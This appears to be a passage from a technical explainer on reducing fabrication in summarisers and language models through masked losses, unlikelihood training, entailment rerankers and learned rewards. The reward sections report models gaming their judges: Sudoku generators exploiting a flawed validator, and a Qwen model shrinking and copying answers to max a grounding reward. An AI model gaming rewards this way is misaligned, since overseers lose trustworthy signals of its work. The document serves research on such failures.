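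### Leaving unsupported words out of the loss

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, changed the loss and kept the references as they were. Each reference word gets a mask M_i, which is 1 if the source supports the word and 0 otherwise.

```
L(θ) = − Σ M_i · log p_θ( y_i | y_1 … y_(i−1), x )
```

This is the second line of the worked example, written for a whole summary. Goyal and Durrett took their human labels from the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, using 2,000 to train a detector and 500 to test it.

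The detector checks grammatical links between pairs of words, such as the link between "2016" and "election" in "the 2016 election". It predicts whether the source supports the relation that each link expresses, and if any link is unsupported, it classifies the whole summary as unsupported. With span labels, the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 70.9% for the same kind of detector with only a yes-or-no label for each summary. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported summaries, so guessing gives 50%.

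They also tried training detectors without human labels. Earlier researchers had used artificial errors, made for example by swapping one name for another in a correct summary or by taking a poor automatic paraphrase. Detectors trained on tens of thousands of these examples did barely better than guessing, scoring between 50.9% and 53.6% with swapped names and similar errors, and between 51.6% and 54.2% with paraphrases. Real summarisers trained on XSum made mistakes that differed from the artificial ones. However, the human labels from XSum did not carry over well to other material. On CNN/Daily Mail, the best detector trained on them scored 55.9%, while detectors trained on artificial errors scored up to 76.7%. Someone who wants to mask a new dataset may well have to pay for new labels.

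To decide which words to mask, Goyal and Durrett marked a word as unsupported if any of its links failed. The rule is crude. In the Goldsmith reference it would mask "election" along with "2016", since a failed link connects them. On the test summaries, the version of the detector that they used had a precision of 62.0% and a recall of 83.9%. In other words, annotators had found nothing wrong with 38 of every 100 words that it marked, and it missed 16 of every 100 words that they had marked. They picked this version because it did best on the test data, so both figures are somewhat optimistic. (A version chosen without looking at the test data got 57.5% and 74.7%.)

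Mistakes by a detector like this do less harm in masking than in filtering. Masking a word by mistake removes one position in one example from the summariser's training, while dropping a headline by mistake removes the whole pair. Unsupported text that the detector misses does the same harm with either method.

The summariser was a version of BART, a pretrained Transformer, already trained on XSum. The researchers trained it further on 50,000 XSum examples in three ways: with the ordinary loss, with Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation, and with the mask. Seven crowd workers then judged whether each of 50 summaries from each model was factual, meaning supported by the article.

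| Training | Judged factual by people | Summaries with an error, by the detector | Words in error, by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 37.4% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| Loss truncation | 39.1% | 70.9% | 31.1% |
| Masked loss | 46.5% | 61.4% | 23.7% |

The last two columns have the same weakness as the headline classifier's scores, because the detector that selected the training words also graded the results. The human column doesn't depend on the detector. The gain of 9.1 points amounts to four or five summaries out of 50, and more than half of the judgements on the masked model were still negative. The workers answered only the question about support, so their ratings don't show whether masking made the summaries clumsier or less complete.

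One possible reason the gain was limited is that masked words drop out of the formula's sum but remain in the context for later words. The model still learns to write "election" after "the 2016", and it gets no example of what to write after "the" when the year is unknown. BART had also been trained on XSum references before the masking began. Masking keeps it from learning "2016" again but does not directly undo what it had already learned.

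#### Using the loss itself as the label

Loss truncation needs no labels, because it assumes that the references with the highest loss are the bad ones. In the comparison above it gained less than two points. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) gives a plausible reason: averaging the loss over a whole summary hides a single bad word among many easy ones. In that paper, dropping individual high-loss tokens, starting after 5,000 training steps, made summaries more consistent with their sources without increasing copying.

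That works only if unsupported words have a higher loss than supported ones. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) reports the average loss of supported and unsupported entities in five datasets. On Cochrane, a set of medical texts, unsupported entities had an average loss of 2.45, against 0.52 to 0.60 for supported ones, so a threshold between them would work well. XSum is the exception, with an average of 1.87 for unsupported entities, against 1.93 for supported ones in references with errors and 2.58 in references without. A second set of figures in the same table also shows this reversed order for XSum, although the paper concludes generally that non-factual tokens have the higher loss.

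A model trained on XSum learns to predict added details, which is probably why the loss no longer identifies them. If so, the loss is least useful as a substitute for human labels on the datasets that most need cleaning.

### Lowering the probability of contradictions

Masking keeps a model from learning unwanted words, whereas unlikelihood training is meant to make it stop using words it would otherwise write. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck et al., 2019) introduced unlikelihood training to stop language models from repeating themselves. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li et al., 2019) applied it to chatbots that contradict what they or their assigned character said earlier. The loss combines the usual likelihood term with a term that penalises the model for giving probability to unwanted words.

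```
L     = L_MLE + α · L_UL
L_UL  = − Σ_t Σ_c β(c) · log( 1 − p_θ( c | x, y_1 … y_(t−1) ) )     over every c in C_t
```

L_MLE is the ordinary loss on good text. C_t is the set of tokens to penalise at position t, β(c) is the weight of token c, and α is the weight of the whole penalty. The term −log(1 − p) is close to zero when the model gives the token a low probability p, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. In the worked example, C_t contained only "2016", and both weights were 1.

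For contradictions, Li and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained with L_MLE on acceptable replies and with L_UL on contradicting ones. C_t was the next token of the contradicting reply, so the penalty applied to every word of it. The labels came from an existing dataset, Dialogue NLI. Crowd workers had reduced sentences to triples, such as (I, dislike, running), and the labels came from comparing the triples of two sentences, not from workers judging contradictions directly. The training data contained about 310,000 pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first or was neutral towards it, and 110,000 in which it contradicted the first.

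The test measured which of two prepared replies the model gave a higher probability. The lower rows of the table below use perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A lower perplexity means the model gives the text a higher probability.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the unlikelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers an entailed reply to a contradiction | 72% | 96% |
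| Prefers a neutral reply to a contradiction | 18% | 78% |
| Perplexity of contradictions | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Perplexity of neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Perplexity of ordinary human dialogue | 11.4 | 11.9 |

The 18% is far below the 50% expected by chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to word overlap. A sentence that contradicts another usually repeats most of its words, and a model trained in the ordinary way assigns high probability to repeated words. When the model scored replies to a whole conversation, its preference for neutral replies rose from 36.8% to 69.8%, and the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5.

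In this paper's experiments on repetition and word choice, people compared the chatbots and preferred the versions trained with the unlikelihood term. For contradictions, the only evidence is the probabilities above. A model that ranks a prepared contradiction below a prepared neutral reply might still contradict itself when it writes its own reply. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose by a small amount, half a point, but perplexity is at best an indirect measure of fluency.

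#### Words that are harmless elsewhere

Penalising every word of a bad reply seems risky because it also penalises words that aren't wrong in themselves. If "I love running" contradicts the conversation, the penalty lowers the probability of "I" and "love" in that context, and the model has to learn from other examples that only the combination is bad.

An example in the paper suggests that unlikelihood training can teach a model to avoid contradictions rather than particular words. One speaker likes watching baseball but does not like running. After ordinary training, the model gave the reply "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so it hardly distinguished them. With the unlikelihood term, the figures were 226.9 and 9.4. When the researchers changed the first speaker's words to "I do like running", the order reversed, with 3.1 for "I love running" and 247.1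 for "I despise running", so the model had not just learned to avoid the word "love". It could learn the distinction because the dataset has plenty of good replies as well as contradictions. A developer with only a list of bad outputs would have much less protection against a model learning to avoid particular words.

The model did less well on another case. The first speaker said they had worked in real estate for 12 years, and the contradictory reply repeated the sentence almost word for word but changed the number to "fifteen". The reply's perplexity rose only from 3.1 to 17.6. Just one word in the sentence was false. Most unsupported details in summaries are like this, and a label on the complete reply does little to show which word is wrong.

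When the penalty lowers the score of one token, it also raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their probabilities. Take "2016" with its probability of 0.1 again, and suppose the model gives 0.3 to "mayoral" and 0.2 to "2020". The penalty pushes "mayoral" up by 0.033, which would repair the sentence, and "2020" up by 0.022, which would replace one unsupported year with another. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the token-level method in general because it can increase the probability of irrelevant tokens. The problem is smaller in the original use against repetition, where every position also has a correct next word. With α at 1, the remaining tokens rise there only if the penalised one has a probability above 0.5. A contradicting reply has no correct next word, so every token except the penalised one rises at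 each position.

Finally, Li and colleagues counted neutral replies as good ones. A neutral reply neither follows from the conversation nor contradicts it, and invented details generally fit the same definition. That choice suits small talk, where people are expected to bring up new things about themselves. But a summariser trained with the same labels would learn to avoid stating that Khan won the Conservative vote, while nothing in the training would discourage it from adding "2016".

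### Word-level training in 2026

Word-level training against false statements has continued with current language models, though mostly without human judges. In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) use unlikelihood training as one of their baselines. Their labels for summarisation come from FAVA, a dataset of model-written summaries with deliberately inserted errors. A token is labelled bad if it belongs to an inserted error and good otherwise.

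The researchers, at the University of Southern California, attach a small classifier to one of the model's inner layers and use these labels to train the model to predict whether each token is good. They update only a small set of added weights. After training, they discard the classifier, merge the added weights into the model and generate text as usual. They expect a model that has become better at distinguishing good tokens from bad to produce more good ones. Because the method doesn't use the labels to raise or lower the probability of any particular word, it doesn't directly shift probability to the wrong substitutes.

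The table compares the method with two others on material unlike the training data. The first three columns show how well the source supports each sentence of a summary, scored from 0 to 1 and averaged over 11 datasets. The last column shows translation quality. Trained models produced all the scores.

| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Translation (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
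| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 | 0.919 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 | 0.897 |
| Token classification | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 | 0.930 |

Unlikelihood training was narrowly the best of the three on Llama and the worst on Qwen, so its value seems to depend on the model. It came last in translation, behind plain fine-tuning. Token classification did well overall, but on summaries like those in its training data it brought Gemma to only 0.812, compared with 0.837 for supervised fine-tuning. Shorter summaries don't explain the gains, because the Gemma model trained with token classification wrote slightly more sentences than the fine-tuned one and still scored higher on unfamiliar material.

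When Huang and colleagues assigned the labels at random in a control experiment, Llama and Gemma got much worse, but Qwen still improved on its untrained version. Part of Qwen's gain must therefore come from something other than information about which words are wrong. The researchers also found that training on good tokens alone worked noticeably less well than training on a mixture, which favours methods that use the unsupported words over methods that only ignore them.

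Two other papers from the same months use word-level labels for different purposes. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses them in reinforcement learning, where the reward usually covers a whole response. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on labels from a critic model, which reviews each output several times because a single review is unreliable. Repeating the review, like adding annotators, does not remove an error that every review makes.

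Replacing human labels with artificial ones makes word-level training affordable at scale, but it brings back the problem that Goyal and Durrett found in 2021, when detectors trained on artificial errors could hardly recognise the real ones in XSum summaries. Errors written by a language model are presumably more realistic than swapped names. The translation experiment is closer to the older work, because it uses word-level quality annotations from a dataset of post-edited translations. The only evidence that the summaries became more faithful comes from a learned judge, whose scores don't reflect any errors it overlooks.

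## Learned judges that select outputs or supply a reward

Classifiers trained on human labels, like those that filtered and masked training text, can also score a generator's outputs. Researchers can use such a learned judge to choose among finished outputs, which leaves the generator unchanged, or use its score as a reward for training the generator. Using the score as a reward carries an extra risk, because the generator's outputs change during training and may stop resembling the ones the judge learned from.

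### From 2,500 ratings to a score

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) built a judge from ratings that an earlier project had collected. The ratings covered summaries of 500 news articles, with four summaries per article written by systems and one that came with the article. Five crowd workers had rated each summary for overall quality on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average served as the label.

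The judge is a function R that takes an article x and a summary y and returns a score. BERT converts both texts into vectors, and a small network turns these into the score. Böhm and colleagues did not retrain BERT, because 2,500 summaries is a small dataset for that, so they used the labels to train only the small network. They tried two losses for this training.

```
regression    ( R*(x, y) − R(x, y) )²
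preference    − log [ exp R(x, y1) / ( exp R(x, y1) + exp R(x, y2) ) ]     if people rated y1 above y2
```

R* is the human rating. The regression loss trains the judge to reproduce this rating, while the preference loss depends only on the difference between the judge's scores for the two summaries. If the judge gives the better summary 1 and the worse one 0, the fraction in brackets is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Five summaries of an article form ten pairs, so 2,500 ratings provide up to 5,000 comparisons. After training, R can score any summary of any article without a reference summary.

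On articles kept out of training, the preference version's scores had a rank correlation of 0.505 with the human ratings, compared with 0.29 for the best version of ROUGE. It was still a weak judge, since 44% of the summaries it placed among the good ones were not good by the workers' ratings. It also learned to judge overall quality rather than accuracy specifically.

### What selection can achieve

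Suppose 40 of a generator's 100 outputs are unsupported, and a judge selects which ones users see. The table compares two judges that both accept 80% of the supported outputs. The better one accepts 20% of the unsupported outputs, and the weaker one accepts 60%.

| Judge | Supported and accepted | Unsupported and accepted | Unsupported share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 48 | 8 | 8 / 56 = 14% |
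| Weaker | 48 | 24 | 24 / 72 = 33% |

The weaker judge rejects 28 outputs but lowers the unsupported share by only seven percentage points. If it accepted the same percentage of supported and unsupported outputs, such as 80%, the share would stay at 40%. Even the better judge rejects 12 supported outputs.

A summariser usually has to return something for every article, so developers sample several summaries and keep the one with the highest score. This can only help if at least one of them is correct. If 40% of summaries were unsupported and errors were independent, five summaries of the same article would all be unsupported about 1% of the time (0.4 to the fifth power). But summaries of the same article tend to share their errors. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues collected five summaries for each of 200 articles. Only 107 articles had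 both a correct and an incorrect summary to choose between.

### Reranking summaries with entailment models

Falke's group wanted to know whether existing entailment models could make this choice without labelled summaries. People had already labelled large datasets of sentence pairs for training such models. The group split the article and each candidate summary S into sentences, then scored S as follows.

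```
score(S) = average over summary sentences s of [ maximum over article sentences d of N(d, s) ]
```

N(d, s) is the entailment model's probability that article sentence d entails summary sentence s. The maximum over article sentences reflects the idea that one supporting sentence is enough, and the average over summary sentences reflects the idea that each of them needs support.

The candidates came from a summariser by Chen and Bansal that selects sentences and rewrites them. Crowd workers judged the summariser's own first choice incorrect for 42.1% of the 107 articles with a real choice. The table shows the results when five entailment models made the choice instead. The last column comes from a simpler test on 373 triples, each containing one source sentence, a correct summary sentence and an incorrect one.

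| Entailment model | Incorrect after reranking | Wrong choices repaired | Right choices spoiled | Incorrect sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 13 | 23 | 42.6% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 45.8% | 18 | 22 | 37.3% |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 | 41.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 | 35.9% |

Two of the five models increased errors, and only BERT reduced them much. In the sentence test, people preferred the incorrect sentence 16.1% of the time, about half as often as the best model did. BERT was not ready for the final test, so the group used ESIM to choose among 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 new articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones, close to the even split expected by chance.

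In one example, the source sentence reports that the home built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, has opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary states that the home was built for inspection a day after his death, and all five models gave this at least a 96% probability of being entailed. Nearly all the summary's words occur in the source, and entailment models often rely on shared words as a shortcut. Falke and colleagues also point out that the models had been trained on kinds of text other than news.

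The scoring formula probably added errors. A summary sentence that correctly combines two article sentences can get a low score because neither entails it alone, and a longer article has more sentences that could get a high score by mistake. Giving the model the whole article was not a simple fix. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) found that a model trained on ordinary sentence pairs could rank summary sentences reasonably well but not whole summaries, where the source text is long. Results improved steadily as the source texts in the training data got longer.

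Better judges soon appeared. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (2020) reports much higher accuracy on the data from Falke's group after adding training pairs that people had written to fool entailment models. The method in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), which checks whether a summary and its source give the same answers to questions, also beat the older entailment models on the 373 triples. An early form of Goyal and Durrett's detector, which checks grammatical links, came close to the human result, according to *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020). The 2019 failure is therefore weak evidence about entailment judges in general. However, choosing between two sentences is easier than choosing among 100 summaries, where a judge can choose wrongly by overrating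 just one flawed summary.

### How a reward reaches the words

Selecting among outputs doesn't make the generator less likely to write something unsupported. Changing that requires using the judge's score to update the generator's parameters. This is difficult because the generator picks discrete words, so a finished sentence doesn't change smoothly as the parameters change. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, avoids the problem by using the probability of the sentence, which does change smoothly.

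```
J(θ)    = Σ p_θ(y | x) · r(y)                         over every possible output y
∇J(θ)   = Σ p_θ(y | x) · r(y) · ∇ log p_θ(y | x)      because ∇p = p · ∇ log p
        ≈ ( r(y) − b ) · ∇ log p_θ(y | x)             for one sampled output y
```

J is the average reward r that the generator can expect, and its gradient ∇J is the direction to change the parameters θ to increase J. A computer can calculate the last line by sampling an output, scoring it and comparing the score with a baseline b. The update makes every word of the output more probable if the score is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. The same formula gives ordinary maximum-likelihood training when a reference text replaces the sample and the weight is 1. The formula uses the reward only as a number, so any judge can supply it, including a program with fixed rules.

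A common baseline is the score of the output that the generator produces by always choosing the most probable word. Suppose that output for the Goldsmith story ends with "in 2016" and scores 0.3, while the sampled summary leaves out the year and scores 0.9. The update then raises the probability of every word in the sample, with a weight of 0.6. If the two summaries were swapped, the update would lower the probabilities of "Goldsmith" and "2016" with equal weight. Training distinguishes the two words only over many samples, because "Goldsmith" occurs in both good and bad summaries and "2016" mostly in bad ones.

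### Four rewards and the judgements behind them

These summarization rewards rest on quite different human judgements. Pasunuru and Bansal (*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, 2018) used an entailment classifier as the reward, and Böhm's group used its judge of overall quality. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (*Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, 2019) used a rule-based program to extract the facts from radiology reports. Cao, Dong and Cheung (*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*) trained a classifier on labelled names, dates and other entities.

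| Reward | What people had judged | Whose text they had judged |
|---|---|---|
| Pasunuru and Bansal | Accuracy in a general sense: does one sentence follow from another? | Sentence pairs from entailment datasets, not summaries |
| Böhm and colleagues | Overall quality | Other summarisers and the articles' own summaries |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which conditions a report mentions, as a test of the program | Radiologists' reports |
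| *Hallucinated but Factual!* | Accuracy: does the article support the entity, and if not, is it true? | BART, the kind of summariser that they went on to train |

Pasunuru and Bansal compared each generated sentence with the reference summary. Comparing it with the article worked less well, most likely because the classifier had not been trained on such long texts. Very short sentences scored misleadingly high, so Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied the average entailment probability by the length of the generated summary divided by the length of the reference. As written, this correction has no upper limit, and a summary twice as long as the reference needs only half the entailment probability to get the same reward as one of equal length to the reference.

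The trained model's average entailment score rose from 27.2% to 29.0%, but rewarding ROUGE alone had already raised it to 28.2%. People preferred summaries from a model trained with a combined reward to those from an earlier system by 55 to 34, with 11 undecided. They judged relevance, which included correctness, importance and lack of repetition, so the result does not show whether the summaries became more accurate.

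Böhm and colleagues used a learned reward to train the Chen and Bansal summariser that Falke's group had tested. Three people rated 20 pairs of summaries from 1 to 3, and the summaries averaged 2.20 with the learned reward, compared with 1.75 with a ROUGE reward. But the reward trained only the part of the system that selects sentences. The part that rewrites them, where most of the fabrication can happen, had already been trained. In one source article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after Floyd Mayweather had turned up late for a workout, but the new system's summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

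Zhang and colleagues could design an accuracy reward more easily because chest X-ray reports contain a limited range of facts. Their program records whether a summary reports each of several conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The reward is the share of these entries that match the radiologist's own summary, so leaving out a condition lowers the reward as much as inventing one. Unlike ROUGE, it detects the error when a summary wrongly rules out a collapsed lung but otherwise resembles the radiologist's wording.

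On reports from Stanford's hospital, the factual score (an average over conditions that balances inventions against omissions) rose from 55.9 to 65.9. A ROUGE reward without the factual one raised it to 63.2. One likely reason is that the original model wrote the stock phrase "no significant interval change" in 34% of its summaries, twice as often as radiologists did, and either reward made it more specific. Two radiologists compared summaries of 50 reports. They judged those from the model trained with both rewards more correct and complete than the original model's in 31% of comparisons and less so in 14%, but they more often preferred the original's fluency. This is the only one of the four projects in which people checked accuracy separately after training. The program can't detect a wrong adjective or a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing, and no comparable program existed for general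 news.

Cao, Dong and Cheung had the most direct labels. Five annotators checked 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. They found that 15.5% were true but not supported by the article, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. The paper's classifier compares the probability of an entity with and without the article, since the article should make a well-founded entity more likely. It also checks whether the entity appears in the article. The reward is negative for entities that the classifier marks as false additions.

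Their generator learned from existing reference summaries and did not write its own during this training. It therefore had little opportunity to produce outputs that the classifier misjudged, but the classifier's mistakes still affected the training. In a test on the labelled summaries, the classifier found only 56% of the false additions. With the strongest penalty, the share of entities it classified as true rose from 82.8% to 92.5%, and a separate detector's faithfulness score rose from 34.6 to 40.8, but nobody read the new summaries to confirm the improvement. The researchers had also left out entities that the article mentions in another role, so the reward targets an added "2016" but does not directly address an error such as Khan winning Goldsmith's vote.

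### Why a weak judge gets weaker during training

The better judge from the selection example accepts 8 of the 40 unsupported outputs. Suppose those 8 contain an invented job title and the other 32 an invented year. The judge works well as a filter. Used as a reward, it pushes the generator away from invented years but rewards an invented title as much as a true one. If the generator starts inventing titles where it used to invent years, the judge accepts all 40 unsupported outputs along with the 48 supported ones. The developer can see the acceptance rate rise from 56% to 88%, but not the rise in the unsupported share of accepted outputs from 14% to 45%. The judge hasn't changed, but its error rate applied only to the old mix of outputs.

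Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, produced this effect with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The generator received the beginning of a grid and had to complete it. The judge learned from a million completed grids, half of them labelled valid. The researchers deliberately included 500 faulty grids in the half labelled valid, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. This imitates labellers who consistently misjudge one rare kind of text.

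The judge was right about 99.3% of the test grids but accepted each of 1,000 faulty grids ending in 7. A generator trained by maximum likelihood on the same data, including the hidden faults, completed 74.7% of grids correctly. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, while the average reward was above 0.8. In another experiment, every label was correct, but nearly all the invalid grids happened to repeat a number in their last nine cells. The generator learned to avoid such repeats, but 92.8% of its grids without them were still wrong.

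The researchers designed these cases to fail and tuned the training for the highest reward, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often summarisers fail. They do show that accuracy on a fixed test set is poor evidence that a judge is safe to use as a reward. The usual precaution is to penalise the generator for moving away from its supervised starting point, which keeps its outputs closer to those the judge can score accurately. Pang and colleagues also discuss collecting new labels as the outputs change, a remedy that became part of RLHF.

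### A stronger entailment reward in 2023

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) returned to entailment models, which had improved a great deal by then, in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. Their judge and largest summariser each had 11 billion parameters, and the judge compared the summary with the whole article. The reward also included the penalty for moving away from the supervised model.

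```
reward = (1 − α) · log P( entailment | article, summary ) + α · log [ p_supervised(y | x) / p_θ(y | x) ]
```

When the generator makes a summary much more probable than the supervised model does, the second term becomes negative. A larger α therefore keeps the two models closer. The researchers trained on XSum with α at 0.2 and at 0.1, and also changed the sampling settings. For comparison, they used the same judge to filter the reference summaries before ordinary training. Three people checked each of 100 summaries per model and had to answer no if even a slight detail lacked support.

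| Training | Supported, according to the judge | Supported, according to people | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All references | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 |
| Filtered references | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 |

This is much better evidence than there was for the earlier entailment rewards. Human raters judged twice as many summaries to be supported. That gain of 29 points nearly matches the 31-point gain in the judge's scores, so the model with the smaller penalty did not raise its score mainly by exploiting the judge. The raters also found its summaries more concise and more likely to contain the important points. Filtering with the same judge gained only four points, which is within the margin of error.

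People rejected more than 40% of one model's summaries, although the learned judge had approved almost all of them. Roit and colleagues examined 39 rejected summaries and found that 28 had small additions such as names, numbers, places and job titles. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article gave no job title for him. The judge had accepted most of these. The researchers suspect that it draws on knowledge from its own training instead of checking the article. If so, more reinforcement learning with the same judge won't remove the additions.

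Part of the improvement came from writing less. The team looked at 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during training with the larger penalty, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail such as a place or a time, and in 13 it had made a detail more general, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". Leaving out an unsupported detail does correct the summary, but a model can leave out too much. A summariser with 220 million parameters, trained with the same settings, earned its reward with summaries half as long as the references.

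### Rewards for source-based answers in 2026

Current models answer questions from retrieved passages and often write out their reasoning first. Rewarding only the correct final answer can make fabrication worse, because the reward doesn't depend on how the model justifies that answer. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), this kind of training raised the share of fabricated justifications in a medical system from 16.5% to 31.8%. Adding an entailment check to the reward reduced the share to 4.7% without making the answers less accurate. The paper acknowledges that such a check may miss misleading emphasis or a missing caveat. *GRACE* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect. When only the answer was rewarded, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered better, but the faithfulness of its reasoning steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each faithful step improved both, and two separate language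 models each scored the reasoning higher.

Some of these rewards still use human labels. The judge in *HARPO* (2026) learned partly from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported passages in the output of language models. Like the BART labels, these labels mark errors that models actually made, but those models are older than the ones now being trained.

Even with a better judge, a model can exploit a reward that leaves out something users need. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, to write answers supported by retrieved passages. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with their average. The reward rose to 98.9 out of 100, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, the share of copied text nearly doubled to 72.8%, and the correctness score fell from 45.5 to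 27.6. With a penalty for moving away from the original model, answers averaged 60 words and the correctness score was 41.8, both still below the original model's figures.

The paper attributes much of this to giving a whole answer a single reward. In its example, an answer earns full marks although one of its three sentences is copied and another has no substance. Ordinary GRPO makes all three more probable. The proposed alternative scores each sentence separately and makes only the remaining sentence more probable, because the model wrote it itself and the passages support it.

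## Fine-tuning on answers people wrote, corrected or approved

Developers can also use human judgements without a reward. They sample answers from a model, have people rate or correct them, and fine-tune the model on the good ones with the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss. Then they repeat the process with the new model. Many projects start with demonstrations (answers people write from scratch) because the untuned model produces too few good answers. Three of the best-known systems that learned from such answers, LaMDA, WebGPT and GopherCite, also searched for sources, so it is harder to tell how much of their accuracy came from the human judgements.

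### What a rejected answer contributes

Let y_i be a sampled answer to prompt x_i, and let a_i be 1 if people approved it and 0 if they did not. The loss is then:

```
L(θ) = − Σ a_i · log p_θ( y_i | x_i )
```

A rejected answer adds zero to this sum and zero to its gradient. (With a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, REINFORCE without a baseline makes the same update on fresh samples.)

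Suppose a model can write only three summaries of the Goldsmith story, each with its own score. People read the first two, approve the first and reject the second. The last two columns show how strongly training pushes each score up or down.

| Summary | Probability | Training on the approved summary | Training that also penalises the rejected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zac Goldsmith will stand for mayor of London | 0.3 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
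| Zac Goldsmith will stand for mayor of London in 2016 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Sadiq Khan has won the Conservative vote | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

In the third column, the summary with the year becomes less probable because the three probabilities have to add up to 1. But the push of −0.5 on it would be the same if nobody had read it, so the model learns nothing from the rejection. The rejection has an effect only in the last column, which adds an unlikelihood penalty with a weight of 1. This penalty also pushes up the alternatives to the rejected summary, which is why the false claim about Khan stops falling.

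Developers can use rejected answers in a second training objective, such as a penalty. They can also include these answers in comparisons for a reward model, or give them to a model as drafts to correct.

If people reject every answer to a prompt, the prompt is left out of the training set. Suppose a developer samples four answers to each question. A question that the model answers acceptably 60% of the time will have at least one approved answer in 97% of cases, compared with 34% for a question that it answers acceptably 10% of the time. The training set therefore has fewer examples of the questions the model answers worst, unless people write those answers themselves.

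Repeating the loop reduces only the errors that people notice. Suppose the raters are as accurate as the better judge in the earlier example, approving 48 of 60 supported answers and 8 of 40 unsupported ones, and the retrained model reproduces the approved mix exactly. After one round, 14% of its answers are unsupported. If the raters missed those 8 by chance, a second round lowers the share to 4%. But if all 8 contain an invented job title, which these raters never reject, the share rises to 17% after the second round and 21% after the third, because the raters still reject some supported answers.

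### Answers from users and top-rated samples

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that asked its users for better answers during small talk. A classifier estimated the user's satisfaction from their latest message. A message like "What are you talking about?" suggests that the previous reply was bad. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said instead.

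Of 200 sampled responses to this question, 53% were sentences the chatbot could have used word for word. Another 24.5% contained such a sentence, and the rest gave instructions or listed several options. The researchers trained on all these responses without cleaning them. Each training example paired the earlier conversation with the user's response and left out the chatbot's bad reply, so the model never learned which reply had caused the complaint.

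The chatbot chose its replies from about 128,000 that people had written in other conversations, rather than composing its own. It started from either a small or a large set of conversations between people, and the test measured how often it ranked the real human reply first among 20 candidates.

| Examples added to training | 20,000 human examples | 131,000 human examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
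| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 responses to the chatbot's question | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Both of these | 39.7% | 46.3% |
| 32,000 of the chatbot's own replies, filtered by predicted satisfaction | 22.7% | 40.4% |
| 33,000 of its own replies, unfiltered | 19.3% | 39.0% |

Responses to the question helped more than the same number of ordinary messages, probably because each one concerned a reply that had gone wrong. There was also modest evidence for repeating the cycle of collecting feedback and retraining, since feedback on a newer version of the chatbot was slightly more useful. Accuracy was 0.4 points higher when the team collected half of 40,000 responses after retraining than when it collected all of them at once.

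No person had approved any of the replies used in the last two rows, so those rows are not evidence against training on approved samples. A classifier had picked the 32,000, and nothing had filtered the 33,000. The test also treats the reply a human gave as the correct one, so a model that imitates the chatbot is at a disadvantage even when the chatbot's reply was reasonable.

None of this measures fabrication. One user suggested that the chatbot should have said it was 30 years old, which is a good reply in small talk but is still made up. A system trained on such suggestions learns to sound like people, who make claims about themselves that no source supports when they chat.

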